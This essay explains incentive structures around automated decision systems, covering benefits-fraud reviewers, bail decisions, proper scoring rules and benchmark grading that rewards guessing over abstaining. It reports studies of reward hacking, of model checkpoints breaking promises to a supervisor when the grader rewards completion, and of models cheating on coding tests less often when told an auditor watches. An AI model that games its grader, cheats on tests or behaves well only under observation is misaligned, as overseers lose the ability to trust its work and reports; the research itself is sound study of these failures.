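# Incentive analysis of automated decision systems and the people who run them

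## What is the reward structure around a decision system?

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or decides cases that people would otherwise judge by hand, such as loan applications, benefit claims, medical scans or posts on a social network. Usually a model produces outputs, a person checks some or all of them, and an organisation decides what counts as good work for both. Incentive analysis is the study of what each of them gains or loses from the results, and how that shapes the errors each one makes. Economists have studied the incentives of people for decades. Research on the incentives of models is newer, and in that field "reward" literally means a number that developers use to build the model.

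Reward structure here means everything that makes an outcome better or worse for an actor. For a model, it includes the training reward and its test scores. For the reviewer, who checks the system's outputs and can accept or change them, it includes pay, targets, blame, workload and legal risk. For the deploying organisation, which uses the system and sets the reviewer's targets, it includes savings, complaints, fines and next year's budget. These structures rarely align. A wrong decision may seriously harm a claimant without any consequences for the reviewer, and a system can go badly wrong even when everyone in it responds sensibly to their own incentives.

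### The oversight loop

Suppose a city's benefits office uses a model to look for fraud in housing claims. The model gives a fraud score of 0.81 to a claim from a woman whose income doubled in March, and the office sends every claim that scores above 0.70 to a reviewer. The reviewer, who has forty files that day, sees the jump in income and either accepts the flag, which stops the payment, or overrides it. The office counts files closed, money recovered and complaints upheld. Six months later, its contractor retrains the model on the reviewers' decisions and treats every accepted flag as a confirmed case of fraud.

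The reviewer's decisions become training labels, so her workload affects the next version of the model. If she accepted the flag because she looked into the income and found something wrong, the new label adds information, but if she accepted it because thirty-nine other files were waiting, the label only repeats the model's guess and records it as her judgment. Claims that scored below 0.70 get no reviewer label because nobody opened them.

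How much a reviewer can change varies considerably from one system to another. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows a device from computability theory, a machine that pauses at certain points to get an answer from outside, and has the human supply the answers. The important difference between systems is how many of those answers can alter the result. In "trivial monitoring" none can, because the person can only let the machine finish or halt it. In "endpoint action" the machine hands over once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction" the person and the machine have repeated exchanges throughout. A route planner that offers a driver one route to take or leave is an example of trivial monitoring, while one that offers several routes to choose from involves endpoint action. The benefits reviewer's role is endpoint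 action because she can substitute her own decision. If she could only stop the process, her role would be trivial monitoring.

Chiodo and colleagues think people doing trivial monitoring are especially prone to fatigue, automation bias (a habit of deferring to the machine) and a lack of courage to halt a process. They also list failures that come from conditions the organisation imposes on the reviewer, such as too little time to react and unsuitable workplace requirements. They warn that the reviewer may serve as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so lets a faulty system stay in use. An organisation can therefore benefit from having a reviewer to blame.

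### What counts as reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring process returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers often call the scoring process the grader. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding model whose reward on each exercise is the number of test cases passed plus the score from a reward model, a second model that typically predicts how much people would approve. Many decision systems learn instead from labelled examples, and there the number is a loss, a penalty for missing the label. Training also uses the loss to adjust the model, but aims to lower it rather than raise it.

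Evaluation scores, unlike training rewards, do not change a model's parameters. People use them to decide whether the office buys the model, which of four candidate versions goes into service, and whether the developer trains it again. This still creates pressure to score well, because a version that scores badly does not reach users.

The reviewer's rewards are more varied and mostly unwritten. Pay may depend on a daily target or only on attendance. The reviewer may be blamed for wrongly stopping a payment, for missing a fraud, or only for errors that reach a newspaper. Time is perhaps the easiest incentive to overlook. If accepting a flag takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification, the office has given the reviewer a reason to accept it, whether or not anybody meant to.

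### Principals, agents and proxies

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, has another party, the agent, act on its behalf and cannot fully observe what the agent knows or does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this economic theory to AI and identifies two points at which the principal lacks information. Before the work starts, an employer knows less than the candidate does about the candidate's abilities. Afterwards, it may still be unable to tell whether the work was good. Closer monitoring helps but costs money, and the principal often hired the agent because it lacked the skill to do or judge the work itself. An office buying a fraud model lacks information at both points. It cannot easily tell in advance how the model will treat its own claimants, and for most claims it never learns whether they were fraudulent.

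The office employs the reviewer to learn more about one agent, the model, but she is a second agent whose diligence the office also cannot see. When she accepts the model's output, the file contains the same record whether or not she checked it carefully.

Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that writing a task specification for every scenario is impractical, so instructions alone are not enough. The usual remedies are to monitor the agent and realign its incentives. Gabison and Xian add that realigning incentives requires the principal either to know what "motivates" an AI agent or to assume that it responds as a person would.

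The principal can reward only what it can observe, so when the outcome it wants is hard to measure, it rewards a proxy measure instead. A claims office might reward staff for closing files rather than for deciding claims correctly, and a training process might reward a language model for a reward model's approval rather than for helpful answers. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy tracks the goal while nobody has a reason to raise it directly, but once people or training algorithms are rewarded for raising it, they find ways to do so without advancing the goal.

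*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) expresses the machine version in symbols. It uses r\*(x, y) for the true value of output y in situation x, which nobody observes, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy used in training, which is built from human annotations, labels by other AI models or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified when r̃ fails to preserve the order of preference that r\* implies. A proxy that gives every output ten points too many does no damage, because the order stays the same, but ranking a confident wrong answer above an honest "unknown" does. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality. Further optimisation can lead to reward hacking, in which the model moves towards outputs whose surface features drive up the score while their true value falls.

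How bad does it get? *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works with about the simplest model one could write, M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them. Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. A standard result then gives the average of the goal among cases with measured value m:

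E[G | M = m] = m · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ξ)

When the goal G and the discrepancy ξ have equal variances, each extra point on the measure M brings half a point of G. The measure overstates progress, but pursuing it still helps. If ξ instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than G has, enormous discrepancies, though rare, are far more common than enormous achievements, and the highest values of M come almost entirely from ξ. Among those values, M and G correlate negatively, and maximising the measure harms the goal.

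The benefits office shows why the second case is not unusual. A very good reviewer might close twice as many files as a colleague, but a reviewer who has stopped reading them can close twenty times as many. Rewarding the reviewers who close the most files therefore mostly rewards those who don't read them.

### The reward surface

The reward surface, R(s, a), is the reward an actor gets for each available action a in each situation s. It includes situations that designers never considered when they wrote the targets or training rewards, because actors meet those too.

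The designers of the benefits office presumably thought about correct and mistaken flags, but perhaps not about a file in a language the reviewer cannot read. Her incentives still apply in that case. Accepting the flag takes ten seconds and draws no questions, overriding it requires a justification she cannot write, and sending for a translator makes her miss her daily target. Nobody decided to reward guessing in that situation, but the incentives favor it. The same problem arises with models. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme value.

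In reinforcement learning, "reward surface" also refers to a plot of a policy's expected return (the total reward it collects on average) over the parameters of the network that produces the policy. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted such surfaces for 27 standard training environments in *Cliff Diving* and found frequent "cliffs", where a small further step in the direction of training makes the return collapse. Each point on their surfaces is a complete policy, and its height is an average over all the situations that policy meets, so a situation that comes up once in ten thousand cases barely changes it. The rest of this analysis uses the sense defined here because it gives each situation its own place on the surface, however rare the situation is.

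### How far models and people compare

Models and people are comparable at the level of behaviour, because rewarded behaviour becomes more common in both. Training strengthens whatever produced the reward in a model, while people learn, form habits, and lose their jobs if they keep missing targets. It therefore makes sense to ask what the reward surface favours in a given situation and to expect errors in that direction.

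Incentives for people and training rewards for models take effect at different times. If the office announces a bonus for well-founded overrides on Monday, reviewers may behave differently that afternoon, before anyone is paid, because people anticipate pay and blame. A change to the training reward affects decisions only after a new round of training has altered the model's dispositions and the new version has replaced the one in service.

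A model trained with reward does not have to want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were about rubbish and bins, so the robot does not have to care about the button. One objection is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce models that want it. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that pursue fitness as such.

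Turner acknowledged a weakness in the argument because he had not analysed what happens when a language model is pretrained before reinforcement learning. Pretraining exposes such a model to a great deal of text about rewards and graders, so it may already have reward-directed reasoning for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They agree that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all, and reserve the term reward-seeking for behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader. To measure it, they trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both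 copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Both were intermediate versions without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, the result makes it hard to treat "a model does not want reward" as a general rule. A model need not want reward, but some come to act rather as if they do.

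The reward structure alone is not enough to determine which motivation a model has. *The behavioral selection model* lists several that could earn the same maximum reward in training: pursuing reward itself, pursuing a long-term aim that high reward happens to serve, or following a set of narrower habits that together cover the training tasks. Models with these different motivations may behave identically until they meet a situation that training did not include.

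Incentives stated in words are therefore unreliable with models. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on hard science and engineering questions, with 25 trials per question. They promised the models tips of up to a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch them or report them to HR. Overall accuracy hardly changed, although accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, with no usable pattern. The promised tip also never existed for the model in the way that training reward does.

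Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could fully pass. Threatening shutdown did not change how often the models that cheated did so. Telling models that a human auditor would review every file change cut cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% of attempts to 75%, and by Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 of 60. It had no clear effect on DeepSeek, Qwen or Gemini models. The size of the effect is uncertain because the breakdown by model was exploratory and the planned test across models was not significant after correction. GPT-5.6 Sol had declined the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, so asking the models beforehand would have done little to predict their cheating.

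Kolt raises a different doubt about applying human incentives to models. Bonuses and penalties address motivation, but models often fail because they lack competence. If a customer-service model gives out the wrong refund policy because the question is unfamiliar, a bonus won't help, since the model isn't holding back effort. Giving models a financial interest might even create the conflict of interest that bonuses and penalties are meant to solve in people.

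## Why ask which errors are rewarded or punished?

A reviewer who knows the exact probability that a claim is fraudulent must still decide how high that probability has to be before she stops the payment. Her decision depends on the consequences she faces for each kind of error. A false positive is acting when she shouldn't, such as stopping an honest claimant's payment, and a false negative is failing to act when she should, such as paying a fraudulent claim. Two equally well-informed people who face different consequences for these errors will treat the same file differently, even though neither has misjudged the facts.

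### The threshold rule

A payoff table lists what an actor gains or loses for each combination of action and true state. In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing, a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN. Let p be the probability that the claim is fraudulent. Stopping the payment is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Paying is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p · C_FN. Stopping is cheaper when

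(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad and 0.9 if a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a missed fraud. Doubling the severity of both errors doesn't change the threshold, because only the ratio matters. The same calculation determines whether a language model gains more by answering a question or by declining when wrong answers are penalized.

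Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that under this rule it can be right to act on the less probable possibility. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. It earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate payment and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 23%, but a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%.

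We cannot infer an actor's threshold from accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, because it counts both kinds of error equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that ranking models by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by the harm their errors cause when both kinds of error are equally harmful. They think this assumption is rarely fair. In criminal sentencing, for example, it would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences that were not about healthcare, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy.

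### One set of claims, two sets of costs

Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 claims and a calibrated model, meaning that, for example, 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 are fraudulent. The model scores 600 claims at 0.1, 200 at 0.3, 100 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.95, so 275 of the claims are fraudulent.

The social cost of an error is the total harm to everyone affected. Suppose this is 9 for a wrongful stop, mostly borne by a claimant who falls behind on her rent, and 1 for a missed fraud. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the office should stop only the 100 claims scored 0.95. Five of those claimants are honest, and 180 frauds among the other claims go through. The total social cost is 5 × 9 + 180 × 1 = 225.

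The reviewer faces different penalties. A claimant who loses a payment may never learn who stopped it, while an auditor who finds a missed fraud will see the reviewer's name on the file. Suppose her penalty is 1 for a wrongful stop and 4 for a missed fraud. Her threshold is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so she stops 400 claims, 185 of them wrongly, and misses 60 frauds. Her total penalty is 185 × 1 + 60 × 4 = 425, compared with 725 under the 0.9 threshold. The social total rises to 185 × 9 + 60 × 1 = 1,725.

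| Rule | Wrongful stops | Missed frauds | Accuracy | Social cost | Reviewer's private cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nobody | 0 | 275 | 72.5% | 275 | 1,100 |
| Stop above 0.9 | 5 | 180 | 81.5% | 225 | 725 |
| Stop above 0.5 | 45 | 120 | 83.5% | 525 | 525 |
| Stop above 0.2 | 185 | 60 | 75.5% | 1,725 | 425 |

Measured by social costs, the reviewer's conscientious work is about six times worse than having no fraud control. A threshold of 0.5 is the most accurate rule, but it isn't the best one for her or for the public. Better calibration would not help, because the scores in this example are already calibrated and she reads them correctly.

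Changing how much she personally loses from each kind of error would help. Her threshold depends only on the ratio of those losses, so the office does not have to make her bear close to the full harm of a wrongful stop. Personal losses of 0.9 and 0.1 would lead her to the same decisions as losses of 9 and 1.

Paperwork also changes the threshold, because it penalizes even correct stops. Suppose every stop, right or wrong, requires a report that adds 1 to the reviewer's penalty. A wrongful stop now carries a penalty of 2, a rightful stop 1 and a missed fraud still 4. Stopping is worthwhile when 2(1 − p) + p < 4p, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. She no longer stops the 200 claims scored 0.3, and the 140 honest claimants among them keep their payments.

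### Errors that nobody sees

In practice, the reviewer is penalized only for errors that somebody discovers, although the analysis so far has assumed she is penalized for all of them. Some errors are much easier to discover than others.

Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, the police, the victim and perhaps the newspapers find out. But if she detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out, because he had no chance to show it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it arises wherever decisions screen people in or out. Employers, for instance, only see how well someone does the job if they hire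 that person.

Suppose a judge cares only about blame and would receive equal blame for either error if it came to light, but half of her wrongful releases come to light and only one in fifty of her wrongful detentions do. Her expected blame for a wrongful detention and for a wrongful release is then in the ratio 0.02 to 0.5. By the threshold rule, she would detain anyone whose chance of offending is above 0.02/0.52, or about 4%, even though nobody told her that liberty matters less than safety. Real judges respond to many other things too, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that less skilled judges detain more low-risk defendants after a different defendant is arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

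Errors that go unrecorded often hurt someone other than the decision-maker. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company whose records contained repayment data only for approved loans. Approving a borrower who defaults hurts the lender and shows up in its accounts. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant, and the records don't show the mistake. A lender that studies its own records carefully will therefore learn a lot about its bad loans but very little about the applicants it wrongly refused.

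The same gap enters the training data. Suppose the contractor retrains the model on the flags the reviewer accepted using her threshold of 0.2. The new training set labels all 400 claims she stopped as fraud, though only 215 were fraudulent. A model that learns these labels faithfully will score all such claims close to 1. If someone who uses the socially correct threshold of 0.9 then replaces her, the newcomer will stop the same kinds of claim and make the same 185 wrongful stops, because the first reviewer's private incentives are now built into the model's probabilities.

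The developer can fill in the missing outcomes in other ways, but each one requires a guess. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five methods on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases, where a model had to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The first method uses the recorded outcomes unchanged. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, because the jail brought the others to court, so the model learns that the people judges trusted least are very reliable. The second method records every detained defendant as a failure to appear. This assumes that the judges were always right, and Steging and Zbiegień warn that it can become a self-fulfilling loop. The other three methods are to drop the detained defendants, to drop them and give more weight to released defendants who resembled them, or to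 copy outcomes from the most similar released defendants.

The choice among these methods changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. Nobody can tell from the data which method is right, because the events that would settle it never happened. Accuracy on the recorded outcomes doesn't help, because it favours whichever method agrees with the records. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two methods as lower and upper bounds on risk. They also point out that a defendant cannot contest a filled-in label by proving what he would have done.

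Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that dropping the unseen cases can lead to a model as far from the right one as possible, even though it may look cautious. Their example can be read as a lender with two groups of applicants, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. All the applicants would repay, but the lender's model is so simple that raising its score for one group lowers it for the other. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best model would score the groups equally. Suppose instead that the model starts with a slight preference for the small group, so the lender lends only to them. They all repay, and retraining on those repayments pushes the preference to its maximum. The large group never gets a loan, so the lender never sees the repayments that would correct the model. This is a constructed worst case with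 an unrealistically crude model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. To limit how far the model can drift, Valdrighi and colleagues keep the rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them within a plausible range.

Researchers can learn something about the unseen errors because some judges are more lenient than others and courts often assign cases more or less at random. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe one method in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. An algorithm chooses which of the defendants released by lenient judges to detain, until the detention rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers then compare the crime that remains with the crime under the stricter judge. Because the algorithm only adds detentions, every outcome the comparison needs is on record. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used such variation among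 judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and estimated in a simulation that an algorithm could cut the jail population by up to 42.0% with no increase in crime. If that is roughly right, judges were detaining many people needlessly, and ordinary court records would not have shown it.

A randomised trial offers another way, because it can show the difference in wrongful detentions between two groups even when the number in each is unknown. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Randomisation makes the share of harmless defendants the same, on average, in both halves of the trial. Harmless people who are released can be counted, so if judges with the recommendation release 40 more of them than judges without it,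 they must also have detained 40 fewer. Across 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's errors. Following the algorithm alone would have produced more needless demands for cash bail than the judge's own decisions did.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The reviewer's threshold distorts her decisions and can also distort what she reports. If the office asks her for a yes or no, her answer combines her estimate of the probability with how each kind of error would affect her. The office could instead ask for the probability and apply the social threshold itself, but it would then need a reward that makes reporting her true estimate her best option.

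Rewards of this kind are called proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the reported probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim was fraudulent and 0 if not. Lower is better, so subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a reward, and an honest report maximises the expected reward.

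Suppose the reviewer believes a claim has a 0.3 probability of being fraudulent. If she reports 0.3, her expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.3 and faces a squared-error penalty, her expected penalty is 0.25 if she reports 0.5 and 0.30 if she reports 0. In general, if she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes.

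Squaring the gap is essential. If the office based her penalty on the plain distance between report and outcome, an honest report of 0.3 would bring an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 0 would bring only 0.30. That rule looks just as fair, but she would do best under it by calling every unlikely fraud impossible. Scoring by accuracy has a milder defect. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a penalty based on a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold the report falls. With a threshold of 0.5, reports of 0.01 and 0.49 earn the same score, so an actor has no reason to distinguish them.

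Developers can use the same scores to train and compare models. Flores and colleagues restate an old result that the Brier score equals the cost of a model's decisions averaged over all possible cost ratios, if the model's user sets the threshold to match the costs. So a developer who does not know which threshold the office will choose can still reward the model for being useful at many of them.

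Proper scoring has two limits. It needs outcomes, and there is no outcome to score for a detained defendant or a refused borrower. It also makes honest reporting the best strategy only when the score is all that is at stake. If the reviewer's reported probability of fraud decides whether a payment stops, and she still takes the blame for missed frauds, she may accept a slightly worse Brier score to report a probability high enough to protect herself.

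### When the costs are in dispute

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the social costs. People disagree about how many missed frauds are as bad as a family going without rent money, some of the harms have no price, and an official who gave an exact number would be inventing it.

Every threshold already implies a cost ratio. Solving the threshold rule for that ratio gives C_FP/C_FN = t/(1 − t) for a threshold t. If the office stopped every claim scoring above 0.70, it would be treating a wrongful stop as 2.3 times as bad as a missed fraud. The reviewer's threshold of 0.2 implies that a wrongful stop is only a quarter as bad as a missed fraud. If the ratio isn't written down, whoever sets the threshold chooses it, and Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in criminal justice the builders of the algorithm sometimes make that choice alone.

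However, the implied ratio describes somebody's values only if the scores are calibrated and that person was free to choose the threshold. An office may set its threshold at 0.70 because it has only enough staff to check forty files a day, in which case the threshold reflects its budget. The calculation is still useful because it shows what the office would have to believe for its threshold to make sense, and people can then say whether they believe it.

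In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure one of these disputed ratios by asking people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. For one widely used risk tool, even defendants in the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Judged by these harms alone, that is justified only if a month in jail is at most a fortieth as bad as the offence. Stevenson and Mayson suspect courts give detainees' welfare less weight than that of potential victims. Such a survey can't settle what liberty is worth, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who defends the existing threshold.

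Some people reject the trade and hold that the state may never jail a responsible adult merely to prevent a future crime. Setting the threshold at 1 can produce the decisions this view requires, but it doesn't capture the reason for them. On this view, detaining someone who would have offended is also wrong, so the payoff table should not count it as a correct decision with no loss. Ludwig and Mullainathan point to a related omission in such tables. A sentencing judge also cares about remorse and culpability, so a tool that predicts only reoffending covers just part of what she has to decide.

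People who accept a trade-off often don't need to agree on an exact number. In the benefits example, any ratio between 1.5 and 19 gives a threshold between 0.6 and 0.95, and every threshold in that range stops only the top 100 claims. Someone who thinks a wrongful stop is twice as bad as a missed fraud can agree on every file with someone who thinks it is eighteen times as bad, and both can see that the reviewer's threshold of 0.2 is wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues took a similar approach in Dane County, varying the weight of a false positive from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a false negative. They found that the judge's decisions were preferable to the algorithm's when false positives were weighted heavily.

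Flores and colleagues apply the idea to choosing a model. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen. Proposed thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, so Flores and colleagues averaged the loss from each model's decisions over that range only. One of the four models had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the lowest average loss within the range, so doctors who disagreed about the threshold could still have agreed on which model to use.

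## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A language model can answer a factual question or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". How confident it should be before answering depends on how the scoring treats a wrong answer compared with an abstention, and most scoring treats them the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that this is a large part of why models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

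### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 10 points and gets about 3,640 birthdays wrong, while one that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

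Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. It therefore scored higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

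Now subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the scorer therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t)

The threshold rule also applies here, with answering as the risky action. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence, and abstaining always scores 0.

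| Threshold t | Penalty L | Score at 60% confidence | Score at 80% | Score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The correct penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the *Nature* version; a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version also notes that a scorer can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error.

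### Where the wrong answers come from

The scoring argument explains why a model would give an unreliable answer, but not why so many of its answers are unreliable. Kalai and colleagues address this with a separate, statistical argument about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They show that the model will generate falsehoods even if every statement in the text is true.

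Their proof compares generating statements with the easier job of sorting them. Imagine a test set in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can act as a sorter for this set if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

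err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_sort is its error rate as a sorter, |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. The factor of 2 arises because each false statement the sorter accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. δ is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

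A calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones. No pattern links people to their birthdays, and a date that appears once in an obituary gives the model very little to learn from. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Models rarely hallucinate the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text.

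Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never does. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't calibrated to the text distribution, and later training could in principle move a language model some way in the same direction. The incentive argument is about why later training hasn't done so more completely.

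The statistical argument is a proof under idealised assumptions. The incentive argument combines simple arithmetic with the claim that developers choose data, algorithms and model versions partly by accuracy scores. That claim is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it by examining the benchmarks, not by documenting developers' decisions. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it declines most SimpleQA questions and scores lower on accuracy as a result.

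### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations used in four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them graded responses as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes its tests; and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades chat responses on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response containing hallucinations might score 5 or 6.

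Kalai and colleagues looked at only ten tests, which they chose for their influence. Less prominent tests do reward abstention. For instance, one test of social bias contains many questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the researchers argue that a developer has little reason to improve on a specialist test if doing so lowers its model's scores on the famous ones.

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. In April 2026, the website Live in the Future reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 57% accuracy on it, the highest of any model up to then. But of the questions it did not get right, it answered nearly nine in ten incorrectly and abstained on the rest. It therefore gave around 37 wrong answers per hundred questions, for a net score of about 20. A model that answered only 40% of the questions correctly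 and abstained on the rest would have scored 40.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A model cannot adjust to a penalty for wrong answers if the benchmark keeps it hidden. Cautious models will do better under a harsh penalty and bold ones under plain accuracy, so only a perfect model could come out best under both. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. Some exams for people already work like this. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates are told so in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such rules to the benchmarks that already matter, including SWE-bench, because another specialist test would be easy to ignore.

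Researchers tested whether open rubrics, which state the penalty for errors, would change which methods look worth adopting. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered all four scores. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who followed the leaderboard would have dropped the safeguard. With a stated error penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30. It also slightly raised scores when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but that comparison slightly favors the safeguard because it then chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

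### Do models respond to the stated penalty?

In the same experiment, but without the safeguard, telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by refusing every question.

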